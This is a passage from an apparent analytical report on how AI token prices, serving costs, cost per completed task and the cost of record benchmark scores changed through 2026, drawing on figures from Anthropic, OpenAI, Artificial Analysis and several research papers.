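These company-wide figures combine two kinds of sale. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges based on use, and 21% from subscriptions. Unlike an API customer, a subscriber pays the same fee, such as $20 a month for Claude Pro, for any amount of use up to a limit. The provider's margin on a subscriber therefore depends on how much that person uses:

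**break-even use, at API prices = monthly fee / (serving cost ÷ API price)**

If serving costs are a quarter of API prices, a provider profits on a $20 subscription until the subscriber uses tokens that would cost $80 through the API. Fees from light users can cover the losses on heavy ones. If nine subscribers each use $20 worth of tokens at API prices and the tenth uses $600 worth, serving all ten costs $195, and their fees total $200.

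Heavy subscribers can cost a provider more than they pay even when API prices are far above cost, so losses on these subscribers don't show whether API prices are sustainable. Price indices also miss most of the changes that affect subscribers. Woolf notes that the 2026 price cuts also applied to usage under coding-agent subscriptions, where the benefit is presumably more usage for the same fee.

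### The price cuts of 2026

Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic lowered prices across most of their ranges. The table shows the main changes in Woolf's timeline, per million tokens:

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 to $0.20 | $6 to $1.20 | $0.10 to $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 to $4 | $30 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | $10, unchanged | $50, unchanged | $1 to $0.25 |
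| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $4 to $2 | $20 to $10 | $0.40 to $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 to $0.10 | $1.20 to $0.50 | $0.02 to $0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $5 to $4 | $25 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, unchanged | $10, unchanged | $0.20 to $0.10 |

Greater efficiency explains at least part of the decline. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects the difference. But the price cuts of 30 July and 21 August applied to models already on sale, so better model design can't explain them. They would have to come from better serving software, cheaper hardware or a thinner margin.

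Competition explains the size of the 80% cut to Luna's price better than the engineering improvements OpenAI credited. The cut came only five weeks after OpenAI announced the model, though a five-fold gain in that time isn't impossible, given the software gains that chip makers have reported. In April, DeepSeek had released V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. With input and output prices weighted three to one, Luna cost 13 times as much as V4 Flash before the cut and 2.6 times as much after it. Two months later, GPT-6 Luna cost only 1.1 times as much.

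Some of the other prices also look like competitive decisions. OpenAI limited the Sol discount to three months, and a lasting fall in costs would not require an end date. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 and $10 and made that price permanent on 10 August, eleven days after the Luna cut. The two companies released their cheaper September models on the same day. Customers can switch providers easily, often by changing one setting. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), an Axios article, quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, as saying that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model comes out.

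Efficiency and competition are complementary explanations for the price decline. Lower costs let a provider cut its price without losing money, and strong rivals give it a reason to do so. Efficiency probably made most of the cuts affordable, while competition determined when they came and how much of the saving customers got.

### Rising rents and falling token prices

While token prices fell in 2026, the price of renting GPUs rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the industry spends more to provide AI than it can charge for it, and that the gap is widening. Anthropic's accounts support part of this. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company bought $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. This compute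 "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing.

The cost of generating a token depends on the accelerator's hourly rent and how many tokens it generates in that hour. If rents rise 20% and token prices halve, a provider keeps the same margin as long as each accelerator generates 2.4 times as many tokens per hour. Better software and smaller models can produce a gain of that size, so the two price trends alone don't show whether margins are shrinking.

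The token indices also overstate how far prices have fallen for the same work. Phillips reported in October that Silicon Data's index had dropped 54% since late May and Ramp's 48% since late February. Both measure the average amount paid per token, so they fall when customers switch to cheaper models or agents reuse more cached text. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rates, a customer whose tokens are 80% cached input, 18% new input and 2% output pays an average of $2.56 per million tokens. If the mix changes to 95%, 4% and 1%, the average falls 57% to $1.10 without any change in the rates. Cached tokens are also much cheaper for the provider to process.

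Company accounts are better evidence, though mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters, though adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars. Price cuts and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. Compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, and would still have been 56% with the $600 million added back to revenue. Most of the pressure on the margin therefore came from higher compute spending, some of it for research, rather than from lower token prices.

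Phillips is right that rents and token prices have diverged and that Anthropic's margin has narrowed. But the broader claim, that the industry charges less than its costs and is falling further behind, fits neither company well. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its adjusted costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same two quarters, but it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

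### Dividing the decline into causes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate competition from technical progress by comparing open-weight models with the whole market. They assume that competition between hosts keeps open-weight prices close to the cost of running the models. The fall in open-weight prices then measures technical progress, and any faster fall in the whole market measures shrinking margins:

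**total decline = competition × hardware × algorithms**

For GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all frontier models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.15 for competition. For hardware, they assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for "algorithms", which covers every other technical improvement. The percentages below are shares of the total decline in logs:

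| Frontier models | Total | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.15 (9%) | 1.43 (21%) | 3.2 (70%) |
| AIME | 11.7 | 2.5 (37%) | 1.43 (15%) | 3.3 (48%) |

The algorithm factors for GPQA Diamond and AIME are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks is attributed to competition. It's hard to see why margins would have shrunk so much faster on mathematics than on science when customers buy the same models for both. The difference could easily be noise. If the two price declines behind each competition factor are treated as independent, the 90% interval is about 0.4 to 3.4 for GPQA Diamond and 0.8 to 8 for AIME. That assumption is only roughly right because the declines share some models. Both intervals include 1, which would mean competition had no effect.

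The result also depends heavily on which models the calculation includes. For all the models in the data, the same arithmetic gives a very different division:

| All models | Total | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.8 | 3.1 (85%) | 1.43 (27%) | 0.85 (−12%) |
| AIME | 7.0 | 2.6 (50%) | 1.43 (18%) | 1.9 (32%) |

The GPQA Diamond breakdown isn't believable, because competition now accounts for most of the decline and algorithms appear to have got worse. The "competition" factor includes every difference between open-weight models and other models, such as how many tokens they use and what their developers designed them for. The frontier figures depend on the same comparison.

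### Testing the two assumptions

The method works if open-weight margins are stable, even if they are large. Price equals cost / (1 − margin), so a margin that stays at 50% makes the price twice the cost at both dates and doesn't affect the rate of decline. But if the margin on open-weight models fell from 85%, DeepSeek's theoretical figure for R1, to 50% within a year, prices would fall 3.3-fold, as much as the whole algorithm factor, without any technical progress.

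Nobody has published a series of margins for open-weight hosts, but margins probably shrank as more hosts entered the market. If so, the algorithm factor is too high and the competition factor too low. Gundlach and colleagues' data provide weak evidence that competition affected closed-model prices. Prices for closed models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, with no similar drop afterward in open-weight prices.

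The hardware assumption matters less. Gundlach and colleagues take it from Rahman's (2024) Epoch AI analysis, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% improvement in performance per dollar divides the cost by 1.30, not 1.43. Epoch AI's later estimate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 would divide it by 1.49. Across that range, the algorithm factor stays between 3.1 and 3.6 on the two benchmarks.

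A steady rate of hardware improvement still describes hosts' costs poorly. It measures arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on memory, and it leaves out changes in rents. If the rent of an existing chip rises 20% in a year, its hardware factor is 1 / 1.2 = 0.83, so hardware pushes token prices up. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, before the rise in rents that Phillips describes. Applying their hardware factor to 2026 could attribute a saving to hardware that hosts renting at current prices never received.

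### Other estimates

*Intelligence per watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy per unit of power for models that run on local devices, so prices and margins don't affect it. Gundlach and colleagues cite its 3.1-fold gain from better models, with hardware held constant, as similar to their own 3-fold figure. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year, or roughly half their rate on a log scale.

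The two studies measure different things, so the slower rate doesn't prove that their estimate is too high. If a new model answers 80% of questions correctly with the same power that an old one needed to answer 40%, accuracy per watt has doubled. But the cost of scoring 40% may have fallen much further, because a far smaller model could now reach that score.

Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs to a residual and −0.9% to GPU hardware. Like the algorithm factor, the residual is whatever the measured causes don't explain. Because Du uses prices, the residual also includes shrinking margins, so it can't show that software and model design caused the decline.

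Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. Du tested every possible date and kept the one with the strongest result, but the reported p-value of 0.005 appears to have been calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance. Correcting for the search makes the result borderline at the usual 5% level. The cause of the break is also unclear, because OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek released V2 that month, and both models could have been cheaper to run as well as more competitively priced. Du's figures on market structure are better evidence of growing competition. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026.

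### Why software and model design are hard to separate

The algorithm factor combines better serving software with more efficient models. It also includes the effect of growing demand, which fills batches and lowers the cost per token even if the software and models stay the same. These causes are hard to separate in price data because a provider usually changes several at once, often by releasing a new model with new software.

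Even with perfect cost data, the share of the decline assigned to each cause could depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a million tokens cost $12 with an old model on old software. The new software alone would lower the cost to $8, the new model alone to $6, and both together to $2. If the provider changes the model first, the model appears to cut the cost 2-fold and the software 3-fold. If it changes the software first, the software appears to cut the cost 1.5-fold and the model 4-fold. The total reduction is 6-fold either way, but the model's share, measured on a log scale, is 39% in the first case and 77% in the second.

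This happens whenever a model's design and its software work better together. For example, a mixture-of-experts model saves much more when the software can handle very large batches. Lower numerical precision is hard even to classify, because it changes both the model's weights and how the system runs them.

A controlled test could still measure each effect. Researchers could run one open-weight model on the same chip with successive versions of the serving software, then run successive models on one version of the software. They would need to hold answer quality and speed constant and record the cost of computing instead of the price. The software gains on AMD and NVIDIA chips described earlier come from comparisons of the first kind, but those comparisons cover a few months on particular systems, which is too little to determine each cause's share of the market-wide decline.

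## Cost per completed task and the number of tokens it takes

Cheaper tokens help a buyer only if they lower the total cost of a usable result. That total includes failed attempts and the work of checking which attempts succeeded.

Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and it succeeds with probability p. The buyer pays for one attempt and one check, and with probability 1 − p has to start again from the same position. The expected cost E is then a + c + (1 − p) × E, and solving for E gives:

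**expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / probability of success**

Take a cheap model that costs $0.02 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, and an expensive one that costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time:

| Cost of each check | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.05 | $0.56 |
| $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.67 |
| $1 | $2.55 | $1.67 |

The cheap model needs 2.5 attempts on average and the expensive one needs 1.1, and each attempt has to be checked. The expensive model costs less per completed task once a check costs more than about $0.36. Automated tests of a program can cost far less than that, but a lawyer's review of a contract costs far more.

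Token prices can matter little when people check a model's answers. CatalystNeuro uses a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and decide whether each one reused a shared dataset. In August 2026 a full pass cost a little over $100, compared with several thousand dollars at March prices. If someone earning $30 an hour spent a minute checking each answer, the checks would cost $5,000, and a further 10-fold fall in the model's price would lower the total cost by only about 2%.

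Checks can also be wrong. If one in ten wrong answers passes the check, 13% of the cheap model's accepted results are wrong, compared with 1% of the expensive model's. Errors are easier to catch when a model declines to answer instead of guessing, but current models often guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly.

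The formula assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. In practice, a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again, because the problem may be too hard for it. If a model solves the same 40% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 40%, but retrying the failed tasks doesn't help.

### The cost-of-pass estimates

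Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, applied the formula, without a charge for checking, to ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. They ran each model eight times on each problem and divided the average cost of an attempt by the share of correct answers. They then took the cost of the cheapest option for each problem and averaged these costs over the benchmark. One option was a human expert, whom they assumed was always right and cost $20 for an AIME question and $12 for one from MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty.

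The paper's AIME 2024 results show how much the independence assumption matters. GPT-4o mini cost $0.00056 per attempt and was right 15% of the time, so dividing its average cost by its average accuracy gives about 0.4 cents per correct answer. The same calculation gives roughly 3 cents for the reasoning model o3-mini, which was right 77% of the time. But when each model had only the human expert as a backup, the average cost was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. A buyer would pay the $14.67 average if GPT-4o mini failed all eight attempts on 22 of the 30 problems and the expert had to solve them.

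With all ten models available, the cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite these rates as annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold. They are early estimates, based on a few models over less than nine months. The fitted curve levels off at a floor, and the halving times apply only to the part of the cost above it, so the total cost fell more slowly. Much of the decline also came from models solving problems that had previously needed the expert. With o3-mini, nearly all of the remaining $2.03 is the expert's fee for the few problems it never solved.

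The cost fell less on customer-service tasks that required a model to use software and talk to a simulated customer. It went from $1.22 to $0.73 a task over the same period, a rate of about 2-fold a year, though the test had only 16 tasks.

Leaving out the cost of checking answers can make random guessing look absurdly cheap. Erol and colleagues had a small model answer GPQA Diamond's four-option questions at random. By their measure, a correct answer cost $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best of the ten real models. A buyer who had to pay for checking would need about four checks for each correct guess.

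### What determines the number of tokens

Reasoning length is the largest factor in cost that a customer controls directly. Most leading providers offer several effort settings, and a higher setting makes the model reason for longer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost between $0.82 and $3.26 per task, depending on the setting. The range can be wider for a single request. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 12 cents at high effort, 18 cents at the next setting and 89 cents at the maximum. The prompt was very short, so nearly all of the cost was for output, which implies about 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 output tokens.

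More reasoning doesn't always improve the result. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower on a set of coding tasks at maximum effort than at the next setting down, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three or four answers didn't lower the cost-of-pass on any of six benchmarks. Having the model estimate how many tokens a question needed, and then stay within that number, halved the cost on GPQA Diamond and cut it by 17% on AIME, but made almost no difference on MATH-500.

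The count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, a problem that dollar costs don't have.

For agents, the main cause of high token use is rereading the whole conversation at every turn, including any files and tool results it contains. If each of n turns adds m tokens, the total input is:

**input tokens = m × n × (n + 1) / 2**

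If a task takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 2.55 million in total. At $5 per million, that costs $12.75. Doubling the turns to 100 would raise the total to 10.1 million tokens, almost four times as many.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, the 100,000 new tokens cost $0.50 and the 2.45 million repeated ones cost $1.23, for a total of about $1.73, ignoring any charge for writing to the cache. The saving depends on the cache still being available and the start of the conversation not changing. According to Woolf, 90% to 100% of repeated text comes from the cache. At 90%, the session would cost $2.83.

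An agent that takes fewer turns saves even more. On a test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If every turn added 2,000 tokens, Fable would read six times as many tokens as Astra. But fewer turns can mean less thorough work, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns.

Because agents read much more than they write, cache prices can matter more than the headline rates. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. Most prices fell by only 20% (cache writes, for example, went from $6.25 to $5 per million tokens), but the price of cache reads fell by 60%. In the 50-turn session,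 if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, the price changes alone cut the bill by 40%, from $2.48 to $1.49.

### Costs at equal scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the most useful current comparisons, because it measures the cost per task of each model on the same set of tests. Six of the nine tests in its overall index let the model use tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The first comparison below comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and the others from its later reports:

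| Date | Models | Scores | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Sol 1 point lower | Sol about a third of Fable's |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Equal | $3.26 and $7.63 |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Sol 1 point lower | $0.72 and $3.26 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Equal | Sol about 15% of Astra's |

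Dollar figures from before and after October can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded much of the index that month. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the model's cost per task as $6.24, nearly double the September figure at the same list prices. The new tasks evidently take more tokens.

Much of the difference in cost per task between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 comes from token use. Both models cost $50 per million output tokens, but GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Output therefore cost $1.35 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $3.90 for Fable, and that $2.55 gap is almost 60% of the difference in total cost.

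In the November comparison, by contrast, lower prices could account for the whole saving. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only eleven weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's for input and output and a tenth for cached input, so Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much if the two models used exactly the same tokens.

The saving also shrinks once the buyer pays for checking. Sol's cost works out at about $0.94 a task. If each result took $5 of someone's time to check and the two models succeeded equally often, a success with Sol would cost 53% as much as one with GPT-6 Astra, rather than 15%. Models with the same overall score can also differ in how often they succeed at a particular job. On Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, mainly because it more often left out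 key facts when answering questions about code.

### Whether newer models use fewer tokens

The newest models seem to use fewer tokens for the same result, although the evidence comes mostly from one testing company and from the developers. GPT-6 Astra's prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only about 60% more per task at maximum effort, so it must have used fewer tokens, or fewer of the expensive kinds. It still scored six points higher. On the coding index, it used a third as many tokens as Sol and scored seven points higher.

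OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Some of the company's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), support this. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much. Its largest list price cut was 60%, for cached input, so lower prices alone could not have brought the cost below 40% of GPT-6 Astra's. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. All of Sol's rates are a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, which suggests that it used about 20% fewer tokens.

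There are exceptions. GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol at the same effort settings and scored four points higher at maximum effort. It still cost 31% less per task. The only price change was that cache reads cost half as much, which would explain the whole saving only if they had made up more than 60% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. GPT-6.1 Sol probably also used fewer input tokens. In Willison's drawing test, GPT-6.2 Astra used about 20% to 35% fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra at the two lower settings but 75% more at the maximum, though a single drawing at each setting is very weak evidence.

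These comparisons cover a few leading models over a few months, and Zhu's broader data were not enough to establish whether the price of a completed task fell across the market. Earlier reasoning models, by contrast, often gained accuracy by using many more tokens than the models they replaced.

The effort setting explains why reports about the same model can seem to conflict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) states that the model typically needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same work, and costs up to 30% less per task at the same list prices. Artificial Analysis measured more output tokens per task for Sonnet 5.5 than for any model it had tested before. Both can be correct, because a model that needs fewer tokens to match its predecessor can still use far more when run at full effort for the highest possible score.

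## The rising cost of the best performance available

The price of achieving the highest available score has often risen, even though any given score quickly becomes less expensive to achieve. Much of the increase comes from test-time compute, the computation a system uses while working on a problem. Using more of it can raise a score without changing the model.

### How test-time compute raises a score

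The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can work in smaller steps and catch its own mistakes. A system can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). The extra attempts help little unless the system has a good way to pick out a right answer, such as testing each candidate, having another model judge them or choosing the most common one.

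The Oxford researcher Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds that 100 times as much inference commonly raises a score from about 20% to about 80% on benchmarks that depend on reasoning. Between those points, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute:

**score in % ≈ 20 + 30 × log₁₀(k)**

Here k is the compute per question, as a multiple of the starting amount.

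| Score | Compute per question |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 4.6 |
| 60% | 22 |
| 80% | 100 |

Each 10-point gain multiplies the cost by about 2.15, so the first 20 points add 3.6 times the original cost and the last 20 add 78 times the original cost. Some models level off before reaching 80%. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, also finds that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens.

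### The cost of record scores

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best-scoring model at each date on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They estimate that the cost of running these benchmarks on the record holder rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The trends are based on very few models, with seven record holders for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks.

They use a hypothetical example to show how this can happen while prices fall. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but the next small gain in performance takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 100 / 10 = 10 times as much as the old one. By Ord's rule, 100 times as much inference would add 60 points in the middle of the scale, so returns as poor as the example's are realistic only near a model's limit.

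Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant spending. Among models on the cost-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Holding cost fixed slowed progress much less on the other two benchmarks, by about 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to test could match the score a $1 model had achieved only about three months earlier.

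The GPQA Diamond figure is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that spending caused half the progress. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven record holders, controlling for cost did not change the trend. Cost and release date probably rose together too closely to separate their effects with only seven models.

### What o3's record cost, and what it costs now

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024 when given six attempts at each, and 87.5% when given 1,024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

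| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

Each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra points came from making more attempts and choosing among them, not from longer reasoning in each attempt. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. It took only 11 times as long, presumably because many attempts ran in parallel.

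The dollar figures are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first recalculated them using the prices of another model, o1-pro, then switched in December 2025 to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. One row of its results, for a different set of puzzles, still implies a price of about $600 per million, at which the 87.5% result would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle. The o3 that customers could buy from April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored 53% at medium effort.

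By 2026 the same level of performance had become much cheaper. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). If that run had 100 puzzles and stayed within ARC Prize's usual limit of $10,000, it cost at most $100 a puzzle, which is at most 1/45 of the cost per puzzle of o3's best result.

The true decline is probably much larger. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says the model scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per task. On ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% at $13.62 a task, and GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0% at $1.87. A model that can solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $1.87 each can probably solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less. The cost would then have fallen more than 2,000-fold since o3, in about a year and a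 half. Some of that decline may come from training on similar puzzles, although OpenAI had already trained the early o3 on three-quarters of the public training set.

### When more reasoning lowers the bill

The next record was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of a full run at each effort setting. The standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a second set-up uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

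| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The highest effort setting was the cheapest in both set-ups, whereas higher settings usually raised the cost per task in the previous section's tests. A player that understands a game can finish it in fewer moves, so more reasoning per move can mean less reasoning in total. Preserving the model's reasoning helped more than raising the effort setting. On the games that both set-ups solved at the same setting, OpenAI's software used 49% fewer tokens.

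Better software can therefore set a higher record for less money. But even the cheapest of these runs cost more than six times as much as o3's six-attempt run in 2024.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord argues that the move to reasoning models has made progress more expensive to use. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model from which it was probably built. The comparison estimates how much better the new model would be with the same number of tokens, and attributes the rest of its gain to longer reasoning:

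| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

The further gain on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens, a cost that recurs with every use, unlike the cost of training.

More reinforcement learning could in principle make a model better without longer answers. But Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began as about 1% of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training on text, a further 10-fold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that most later gains from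 this approach will have to come from using more tokens.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold over those eight months. That is about 5-fold a year, at the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain gives as a rough overall trend.

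Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on charts and better training methods can change the slope. In one experiment, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. Denain also complains that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, but this objection is weaker because Ord's preprint includes a version with relative numbers.

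The two positions are largely compatible. Denain agrees that adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens, and that harder tasks usually need longer outputs. Ord expects the cost of a capability to fall after it first appears. Customers who always use the newest capability can face rising bills even as older capabilities get cheaper for those who wait.

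They differ over how much the initial cost matters. Denain imagines a complex programming job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, it reaches $500 in two years, or in almost three at the 5-fold rate of the FrontierMath example. Denain warns that the decline could slow, because very small models may never be good general agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Later evidence, such as GPT-6.2 Sol's tie with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra, favours a fast decline, at least on benchmarks.

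### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

Rising costs can also mean that models are doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a task that takes a person twice as long normally takes a model about twice as many tokens. The worrying case for Ord's argument is when cost rises faster than the size of the task.

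Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, finds some evidence of this in data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. Ord cautions that METR estimated OpenAI's costs from the prices of an older model, and that the sample of models was small.

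A later analysis of METR's data objects that these figures use the spending limit per task, which has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks. GPT-5's median cost was only $1.29 when it succeeded at tasks of one to two hours. The analysis also estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time within a given budget. That length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the budget was unlimited or 1/32 of what a person would cost. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the costs look too low. But unless that bias has grown over time, it doesn't explain why progress was almost as fast under a tight budget. The similar doubling times are the best evidence that most recent progress by agents did not come from spending more on tasks of the same size.

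### Who can afford to test and use the best systems

Expensive inference also makes independent testing harder. Gundlach and colleagues found that running SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars for some models, although the average cost stayed roughly constant. Academic groups comparing many models on several benchmarks must pay such bills repeatedly. Private companies such as Artificial Analysis can afford more testing, but they publish only part of their cost and price data.

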